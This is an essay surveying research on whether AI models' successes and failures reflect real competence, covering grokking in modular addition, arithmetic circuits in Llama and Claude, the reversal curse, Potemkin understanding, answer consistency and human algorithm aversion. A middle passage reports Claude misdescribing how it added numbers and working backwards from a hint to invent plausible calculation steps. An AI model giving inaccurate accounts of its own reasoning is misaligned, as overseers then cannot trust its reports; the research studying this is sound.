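The clearest case of a hidden ability comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add on a clock with 113 numbers. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

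The networks soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After thousands more passes through the same data, their accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as

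cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

This amounts to turning the clock hand by *a* and then by *b*. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On a single circle the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, only slightly less than the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of *k*. A wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

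When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the output that came from these five circles, the network did no better than chance, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. They could then follow the circle method through training.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Training sums | New sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Soon all right | Mostly wrong | Memorised answers |
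| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | All right | Mostly wrong | Circle method develops alongside memorised answers |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | All right | Accuracy rises to nearly 100% | Memorised answers disappear |

In the first phase, the right answers are successes without competence. By the end of the second, many of the wrong answers are plausibly performance errors. The network then has a general method, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as severely hampered by "noise" from the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference.

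This excuse passes the most important test, because removing the suspected obstacle improves the network's performance. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the output from the five circles, the network's errors began to shrink earlier in training than the intact network's did. But the excuse is weak early in the second phase, when the circle method hardly exists. It becomes stronger gradually as the method develops, so the network's failures don't change from missing competence to performance error at any particular moment.

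The researchers also had to study the finished network to know which circles to keep. Someone examining the network halfway through training would have had trouble telling a promising fragment from noise. The study is therefore more useful for explaining a past failure than for deciding whether to excuse a present one.

### A method with its own blind spot

Similar networks can learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used a clock with 59 numbers and found that small changes in a network's design affected which method it learned. Some networks added angles, as described above. Others took the point midway between the two numbers and worked out which slice of the circle it fell in, as if the circle were a pizza.

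On an ordinary clock face, the point midway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the point midway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line identifies the answer. But in the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, the two numbers are directly opposite each other, so all three midpoints are at the centre. The pizza method therefore can't distinguish their sums, which are 8, 10 and 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the method is still more likely to give a wrong answer when they are nearly opposite.

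The networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

If a one-circle network gets a sum of opposite numbers wrong, its method does not work for that pair. This is not a performance error, because nothing interrupted a better method. Millière and Rathkopf cite this study to suggest that a limited method can interfere with a more general one in the same network. That could happen, but in the pizza network the imperfect copies helped one another. To excuse an error as interference, a researcher would have to switch off the limited method and show that accuracy rises.

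### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models combine many partial rules rather than using a general algorithm or memorised sums. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

A neuron is a number inside the network that changes with the input. One neuron in Llama responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes those answers more probable. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, each relevant neuron raises the probability of 158 a little, and together they make it the most probable answer. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce most of the model's correct answers.

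To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. The remaining rules still supported the right answer, which would explain why accuracy did not collapse.

They then compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on those problems. If this is right, the same rules produce the successes and the failures, and the model has no general method that it sometimes fails to carry out. A wrong answer would then show a gap in the model's competence at mental addition or subtraction, not a performance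 error. The right answers still show more than memorisation, because the rules also apply to new problems.

However, the models had to answer immediately with a single token, and they might have got more sums right if they had written out the digits. The study therefore gives no reason to conclude that they could not do arithmetic at all.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more orderly arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how the model adds 36 and 59 using features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could associate with a meaning. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. A second path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

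The second path relies on a small memorised table, but so do most people when they add single digits. The important question is whether the model can use the table elsewhere. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation. The volume number was 36 and the journal had begun in 1960, so Claude had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude was calculating the last digit, because a memorised citation would be unlikely to change in that way.

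The researchers did not trace a wrong sum, but a bad estimate on one of the two paths could produce one. If the estimate came out near 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, the same answer the pupil who forgot to carry gave. A researcher could correct the estimate inside the model and check whether it then answered 95. If it did, the bad estimate caused the error and the rest of the method was intact. Whether that is a performance error depends on why the estimate was bad. If the estimate is always bad for such numbers, the model lacks part of the competence.

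When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no such procedure when they traced its computation. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on a model's own account of its method, such as the rules that models stated for the ConceptARC puzzles.

### Disputed answers

In 2025, researchers also used these techniques to study the kinds of success and failure that enthusiasts and sceptics argue about. For example, a model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas might have memorised "Austin" as the answer to that question, or it might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

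Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers found features for Texas in Claude and replaced them with features for California, which changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A single memorised answer would not depend on the state, so the enthusiast is right about this question. But the question is very easy, and the result doesn't show how often Claude answers harder ones the same way.

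Internal evidence can also support a sceptic. When Claude had to work out the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. That is weak evidence, because their method could have missed the calculation. But when they gave Claude a hint about the answer, they found that it worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead there. If the hint had been correct, Claude's answer would have been correct too, but it would not have shown whether Claude could calculate cosines.

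Lindsey and colleagues also explained one failure. Claude can decline to name a paper by a researcher it knows little about, but when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Claude has features that lead it to decline by default, and features for familiar names suppress those default features. The familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

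This makes Claude's failure to decline a performance error, since Claude could decline and something specific prevented it. This does not excuse Claude's failure to name one of Karpathy's papers. The researchers also warn that they often had to make such interventions much stronger than the model's normal activity, which suggests that they had found only part of the cause.

### Does the method have to be human?

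Claude adds numbers differently from how children are taught at school. Dismissing its method for that reason would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a different method must lack generality, however well the model performs. They propose judging a method by its generality and flexibility instead, so they credit a network that has a general method of addition but not one that looks up sums in a stored table.

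They consider the objection that human thought may be the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and models learn from text that people wrote. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but should not be part of the definition. If "addition" were defined as involving neurons in a brain, no computer could add, and no experiment would be relevant.

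Their test works best for tasks without a fixed limit. On a clock with 113 numbers, a table of all 12,769 sums would never make a mistake, and there would be no new sum to test it on. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained are impressive because they had seen only 30% of the sums. The test's result is also a matter of degree. Llama's partial rules, for example, are more general than a table but less reliable than the written method of subtraction.

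Someone can criticize those rules without being a chauvinist. Nikankin and colleagues mention the column addition that children learn, but they fault Llama's rules for not working on every problem. That would be a fair criticism of a person's method too.

A stronger objection is that an unfamiliar method may fail where people would not. A one-circle pizza network has trouble with pairs of opposite numbers, which are not especially hard for people who can add hours on a clock. A tester who knew only how people go wrong might never test those pairs, and would then credit the network with more than it can do. This is a good reason to test an unfamiliar method more widely before relying on it, but not to deny that it works in other cases.

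It also isn't obvious when two methods count as different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm covers the various methods networks use for modular addition. Likewise, someone could describe Claude and a schoolchild as using different methods, or say that both work out the last digit from a memorised table and the rest separately. Whether the charge of chauvinism holds therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

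### The limits of internal evidence

The most complete explanations are of very small networks. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to explain one network on one task, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still studies two-layer networks. Anthropic could account for only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts. A person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer.

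Outside researchers also usually have to rely on a company's own researchers for evidence from inside its private models. They can examine the inside of models such as Llama, whose parameters Meta has published.

Researchers can also find something in a model that contributes little or nothing to its output. Millière and Rathkopf warn that this could lead people to project human abilities onto models. The pizza networks, for example, have extra circles besides their main ones, and on these the troublesome opposite pairs lie close together. The extra circles look like a solution to the method's blind spot, but Zhong and colleagues found that they contribute little to the final answers. On their own, they produced the right answer only 16.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that the extra circles are left over from an earlier stage of training.

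The opposite mistake is to treat a mechanism as absent because nobody has found it. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into categories that people could recognise, such as ranges and even numbers. They acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model. They also identified the circuit using only problems that the model got right. They could have missed a general method that takes a less recognisable form. Lindsey and colleagues mention later work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who report that language models do use a version of the clock method for addition, among other mechanisms.

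Even when researchers agree on a mechanism, they can describe it generously or harshly. When Claude adds two numbers, an enthusiast might say that it combines an estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit, while a sceptic might call the same steps a vague guess and a memorised table. Both descriptions fit the circuit, so neither settles whether Claude is competent at addition.

The enthusiast's and the sceptic's interpretations become useful once they predict different errors. If Claude's estimate of a sum's approximate size is a weak point, its wrong answers should often have the right last digit but be off by ten, especially when the numbers are unfamiliar. If the estimate is reliable, such errors should be rare. The enthusiast and the sceptic could each write down how many of these errors they expect before giving Claude the sums.

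## Inconsistent answers and what they say about belief

Few people can trace a model's computations, but anyone can check its consistency by asking the same question in different words. Suppose a model reads that Amy is in front of Bob and that Bob is in front of Carl, and answers that Amy is in front of Carl. Someone then rewords the second sentence as "Carl is behind Bob", which means the same, and the model answers that Amy is not in front of Carl. The conflicting answers make it hard to say what, if anything, the model believes about Amy and Carl.

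When a model gives both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a defender would call the wrong answer a performance error, and a sceptic would call the right one an accident. The two answers alone fit either view, so each must have decided beforehand whether the model is competent.

Asking the model more questions could show which of the two readings is right. If it errs whenever the text contains "behind" and rarely otherwise, its errors depend on a known factor. The defender can then predict the errors and try removing their cause, as an acceptable excuse requires.

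A model might also give the same answer to most wordings of a question. If it answered yes or no at random, it would be right on at least nine of ten wordings only about 1% of the time. The correct answer to half of the questions should be no, because some models tend to say yes whatever the question, as they did when judging grammar.

Finally, the model might use its answer in other tasks. If it also puts Amy first when listing the three people in order, accident is a poor explanation for the answer.

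### Facts that models learn in one direction

One well-known inconsistency depends on word order during training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about imaginary people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked GPT-3 for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

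| Order in training | Right answers, same direction | Right answers, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had learned the connection in both directions but failed to express it. They gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name. This kind of comparison has revealed knowledge of grammar that models' answers did not show. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs.

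Models such as GPT-4 have no trouble working out that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", so a failure to understand logic does not explain the result either. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training works. Training on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" adjusts the model to predict the description after the name, but does not help it predict the name after the description.

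"The Reversal Curse" reports a test of GPT-4 on real people. The model named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name from each pair, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4 had read in which order. OpenAI may also have trained it not to discuss private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern. The test also used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly when given the child. If the researchers had started with pairs for which it could name the child when given the parent, it might have failed to name some of the parents when given the child.

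A reversed question is a fair test only if the original statement is enough to answer it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always produce a valid inference. For example, knowing that Socrates is a philosopher is not enough to identify him from a question about "a philosopher". Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by writing descriptions that each fitted only one person.

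### Do people have the same trouble?

People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have often found that backward recall is harder. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as large as a drop in accuracy from 97% to almost zero.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people learn arbitrary pairs in one direction. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, note that nearly all earlier demonstrations of reversal in people were flawed because the experimenters had accidentally trained the backward pairs too or had shown both items at the same time. Navarro and Wasserman removed the backward training and, in a second experiment, put a one-second gap between the items. People still showed robust signs of having learned the pairs in both directions. Matching arbitrary items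 differs from learning facts about film directors, but the result makes it hard to excuse GPT-3 by saying that people are just as bad.

Later models can do better if developers change the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved reversal by training models on text in both normal and reversed order, with names left intact. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

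Ordinary training still produces the reversal curse, at least in small models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that a model with a billion parameters scored near zero on reversals after training on forward facts alone, and 50% after training on a modified dataset. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still lists it as a representative failure. The largest commercial models are harder to judge. Their training data probably includes most well-known facts in both orders, so a right answer does not show that a model can reverse a fact it was trained on in only one order.

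The defender's and the sceptic's readings both fit these results badly. GPT-3's 96.7% was not luck, and its failures in the other direction were not lapses in using what it knew, because it had no detectable knowledge in that direction. In people, "Mary is Tom's mother" and "Tom is Mary's son" normally express one belief, but in these models they seem to be two associations that training can supply separately. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts inside a model and found that a change in one direction did not carry over to the other. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that one cause is inconsistency in how models represent a concept. If that is right, it is more accurate to say which questions about Tom Cruise's family GPT-4 can answer than to say whether it believes the fact.

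### Defining a concept and failing to use it

A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, but then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave them three kinds of task that required using a concept they had defined correctly:

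- **Classifying.** The model decided whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words formed a slant rhyme. It was wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The published rate of 0.55 is on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.)
- **Generating.** The model produced an example that met certain conditions, such as a game in which one particular player has a dominant strategy. It was wrong 40% of the time.
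- **Editing.** The model changed something so that it became, or stopped being, an example of the concept. It was wrong 40% of the time.

These results bear on whether a model acts on what it says is true. A model that correctly defines a haiku should follow that definition when writing one, but often the models did not. Some of the literary failures may be excusable, like miscounting the letters in "strawberry", because a model has no direct access to the letters or sounds of words. But that does not explain the errors in game theory. Some errors in the psychology tasks are debatable because the researchers used a majority vote of experts to decide whether a model's example was correct.

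Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its output was an example. The table gives results for four of the models, with the disagreement rates converted to plain percentages.

| Model | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with itself |
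|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1's answers almost never conflicted with each other, but it made clearly more editing errors than Claude. Its errors look more like stable misunderstandings, while many of Claude's look like inconsistency. The researchers' general conclusion that models have incoherent concepts therefore fits GPT-4o and Claude much better than DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that took only the automatic tests, gave conflicting answers in under 2% of cases.

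### Must a model misunderstand as people do?

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to support a broader argument about exams. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

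An interpretation *f* of a concept is a rule that marks every possible statement or example of the concept as right or wrong, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that *f*\* is the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S*. A person who misunderstands the concept will therefore get at least one keystone question wrong.

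Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues prove that a keystone is a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that such tests are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts in ways that mirror human misunderstandings. This does not follow, because a test is valid for models as long as no interpretation in *F*ₗ other than *f*\* agrees with *f*\* on *S*. Suppose that, under a model's interpretation, every haiku must mention a frog. Probably no person makes that mistake, but asking the model to define a haiku would expose it.

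The weaker conclusion still matters. Examiners choose questions to catch human mistakes, so they have no particular reason to expect the same questions to catch a model's. Models often misuse concepts they have correctly defined, which is good evidence that asking for a definition is not enough.

But the argument also treats people and models unequally. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, although many students can recite a definition and then misapply it. They considered the objection that people would fail the same tasks, but rejected it by citing model errors that they believed people who understood the concept would not make. Scores on the same tasks from people who had defined the concepts correctly would answer the objection better.

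They concede that one might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until one has seen the student use it. So they tried requiring some correct classifications along with a definition, and found that this helped only modestly. However, they credited a model with understanding only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets 90% of such questions right, with independent errors, would pass only about 35% of the time.

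The framework does not allow for performance errors. An interpretation gives one fixed verdict on each example, so a single wrong answer means that the system has the wrong interpretation. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line would therefore count as not understanding haiku.

The same problem affects an automatic test in which models wrote new questions, answered them and then graded their own answers. Claude correctly concluded that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rates a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a judge that understood the concept would have graded correctly.

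That is true only if a judge that understands never makes mistakes. If a system answers correctly 90% of the time and grades correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will disagree with itself in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. That is 0.36 on the researchers' scale, the same as Claude's rate. The average for all the models was 0.62, which would require an error rate of about 19% at each step, too high to explain as occasional mistakes.

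### What accuracy leaves out

Disagreements like these disappear in an average score. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured them with questions in matched pairs. Each question described a line of between 4 and 1,024 people by comparing neighbours, in a jumbled order, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In the second version of the question, some sentences of the form "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and the researchers jumbled the sentences again. They used 200 pairs for each length of line. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

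| People in the line | Mean accuracy | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,024 | 73.1% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 10.5% |

Mean accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. An accuracy of 73% could come from a model that always gave the same answer to both versions and was wrong about 27% of the lines. GPT-4.1, however, changed its answer with the wording in almost a third of the pairs.

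Getting both answers right is always at least as hard as getting one right, which explains some of the gap between 73.1% and 56.8%. A more telling comparison is between 56.8% and the rate expected if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other. On the longest lines, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions and 68.5% of the reworded ones right, so that rate would be about 53%, only slightly lower. At that length, a right answer to one version was therefore hardly any evidence that GPT-4.1 would answer the other correctly.

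Randomness in how the model picks its words explains only part of this. Over all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when asked an identical question again, but only 87.9% when the wording changed. Its accuracy was 93% when the researchers only jumbled the sentences, and fell to 84% when they also rewrote every comparison with "behind".

The errors therefore follow a known factor, but this does not clearly excuse them. Anyone who can put people in order must know that "behind" reverses "in front of". GPT-4.1 evidently knew this, because it answered at least 95% of the reworded questions correctly for lines of up to 64 people. It had trouble applying the knowledge to a very long text.

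Limited computation is a better excuse for inconsistent answers, at least for GPT-5.4, a newer model whose users can set how much it reasons before answering. It gave matching answers to 79.2% of pairs with no reasoning and to 99.4% of the same pairs with the most reasoning, when nearly all of the matching answers were also correct. The model and the questions were the same, so most of the earlier inconsistency came from answering without reasoning first.

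The excuse has a limit. For lines of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting got 94% of the original questions right but only 65% of the reworded ones, and none of its answers reached the length limit. Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they chose which sentences to rewrite, so the length of the line may not be the only cause.

The successes need some discounting too. A person at the end of the line appears in only one comparison, so a solver could find that sentence and ignore the rest, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. A right answer is therefore not evidence that the model reasoned through a long chain, and a wrong one may only mean that it failed to find one sentence among a thousand.

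Agreement alone doesn't show understanding either, since a model that always answers yes agrees with itself perfectly. In a small model, Qwen3-8B, Jiang and Zhai switched off four internal components that they had identified as important for the answer. Agreement between the two versions of the questions rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy fell on both. When they described the lines with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the original questions, although yes was correct for only half. This reflected a habit of answering yes rather than an opinion about the people in the line.

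Jiang and Zhai's own standard for competence requires a model to answer every version of every question correctly, even with a thousand jumbled sentences. They tested no people, but hardly any person could meet this standard, so it has the same weakness as the robustness strategy.

### Inconsistent people and their beliefs

People contradict themselves too. Many of those who fall for the question about Moses and the Ark would say "Noah" if asked who built it. Grzankowski and colleagues also mention anchoring, in which the first information people receive influences their later judgements too much. Someone might give a much higher estimate of a tower's height after hearing a large number than after hearing a small one. Nobody concludes from these inconsistencies that people have no beliefs about the Ark or the tower.

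One reason to make the same allowance for models is consistency. If contradictory answers ruled out belief, people would have few beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we should judge apparent minds in people, animals and machines by the same standards. On this view, crediting a coherent conversational partner with beliefs is a sensible default that further evidence can overturn.

Another reason is that "belief" need not mean anything very demanding. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss two accounts of belief, neither of which requires consciousness. According to Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing a belief if doing so helps to predict behaviour. According to Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the usual causal role of a belief.

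Yet inconsistency makes it harder to attribute beliefs on both accounts. Dennett's account judges an attribution by how well it predicts the next answer. If GPT-4.1 says that Amy is in front in a line of four people, one can safely predict its answer to the reworded question. In a line of 1,024, its two answers match only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses, so attributing a belief predicts little. On Fodor's account, the state behind a correct definition of a haiku should also help to produce haikus. A state that produces only definitions lacks much of the causal role of a belief about haikus.

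Grzankowski and colleagues consider the objection that attributing such minimal beliefs to models is trivial because it only applies a definition chosen for the purpose. They reply that the kind of state Fodor describes is a real kind of mental state, even if human beliefs involve more. This reply works only if the models have such states, and the studies of inconsistency are part of the evidence on whether they do.

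A sceptic can add that we have good reason to excuse people's errors. We excuse the slip about Moses because the same person gets Noah right in other conversations, and because we know from long experience that people who can explain a rule can usually follow it. Whether models are reliable in these ways is disputed. The similarity between a model's error and a human one is also weak evidence that they have the same cause.

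People usually correct themselves when someone points out a contradiction. A tester could check whether a model does the same by showing it both of its answers and asking which is right. The tester should also challenge some answers that were right both times, because a model that gives way to any criticism would change those too.

How a model uses an answer may be better evidence of what it believes than anything it says about the answer. Suppose a travel assistant tells a customer that the train leaves at nine, but says ten when the customer rephrases the question. If it then books a taxi for the nine o'clock train regardless of which wording came last, there is a good case that it believes the train leaves at nine. If the taxi time changes with the wording, the assistant has no single belief about the departure time.

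## Studies of how people judge machine successes and failures

Psychologists and economists can test the charge that people excuse a machine's failures too readily, or discount its successes, because it is a claim about human judgement. In a direct test, researchers would show people the same result, tell some that a person produced it and others that a machine did, and ask what caused it. Most existing experiments are simpler and measure how much people trust a machine after seeing it succeed or fail.

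### Losing confidence after errors

The best-known experiments involve a statistical formula rather than a language model. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The formula did the same tasks with the same information.

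In four of the studies, some participants first saw how accurate the formula's forecasts were, some saw how accurate a person's were (usually their own), some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the formula's next forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

People who had seen the formula's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. Their average error was 15–29% larger than the formula's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Even participants who had seen the formula beat the person chose it less often than those who had never seen its forecasts, and this difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies.

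Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm's results reduced confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a person's results significantly reduced confidence in the person in only one. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If so, people excuse human failures more readily than machine failures.

However, some of the lost confidence was unwarranted to begin with. In the larger airline study, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

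| Forecaster | Estimate with no experience | Estimate after seeing that forecaster's results | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Person | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Participants' estimates for the formula and the person both fell by half, and both were still far too high. On this measure, participants were no harsher on the formula, whose estimate dropped further only because it started higher. When the same participants rated their general confidence from 1 to 5, however, the ratings fell from 3.75 to 3.34 for the formula and only from 2.92 to 2.78 for the person. The double standard therefore depends partly on which question participants are asked. They were right to lower their opinion of the formula, but betting on the person was still a mistake because the person forecast less accurately.

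Participants had a reason to be more forgiving of people. They rated human forecasters as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and a formula that never changes will keep making the same kind of error. But in the second study, participants who received feedback on 15 forecasts hardly improved. Their average error was 29.1 percentile points during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the formula's stayed at about 22.6. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) apply this reasoning about learning to machines, and propose that an algorithm's errors can increase trust if people see them as chances for it to learn.

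A bet is an imperfect measure of what someone thinks a forecaster can do. Most participants who were equally confident in the formula and the person still bet on the person. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the formula against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares results from separate experiments.

### Replications and contrary results

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study as a replication because some similar studies had produced weaker results. With 1,036 participants, they found the effect again.

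Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, though they cite earlier work in which people trusted their friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes.

Many of the contrary results come from experiments in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and can then revise the estimate. According to *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, participants in most such experiments either give more weight to the same advice when they think it came from an algorithm or weigh it the same regardless of source. This may be because participants rarely learn that the algorithm makes mistakes. The researchers therefore preregistered a study designed to give aversion the best chance of appearing, but people still preferred the algorithm's advice. This counts against a general tendency to reject imperfect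 machines. However, people who take advice keep control of the final answer, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to give it up.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) came closer to directly testing how people judge answers. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

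In a recent review of experiments, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to the human option would be more favourable than a random response to the AI option about 56% of the time. They also argue that this aversion is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

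The other review, which MIT Sloan describes, covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not require personal treatment, as in MIT Sloan's example of predicting a product's sales. MIT's *How we really judge AI* concludes that people judge AI case by case instead of being either techno-optimists or Luddites. The review is good evidence that the task matters, but it compared tasks, so it cannot rule out that some people are consistently more generous to machines than others.

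### Judging machines by what people find hard

These studies mostly examine whether people trust machines too much or too little. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) asked which successes and failures change people's minds. They suspected that people assume the same tasks are hard for machines as for humans, an assumption they call "human projection".

One study used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. Researchers measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong, based on an average of about 41 human answers per question. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly. It failed about a fifth of them at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest.

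One group of 222 people then predicted whether a randomly chosen person had answered each question correctly, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, compared with 85% and 30% for a random person. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

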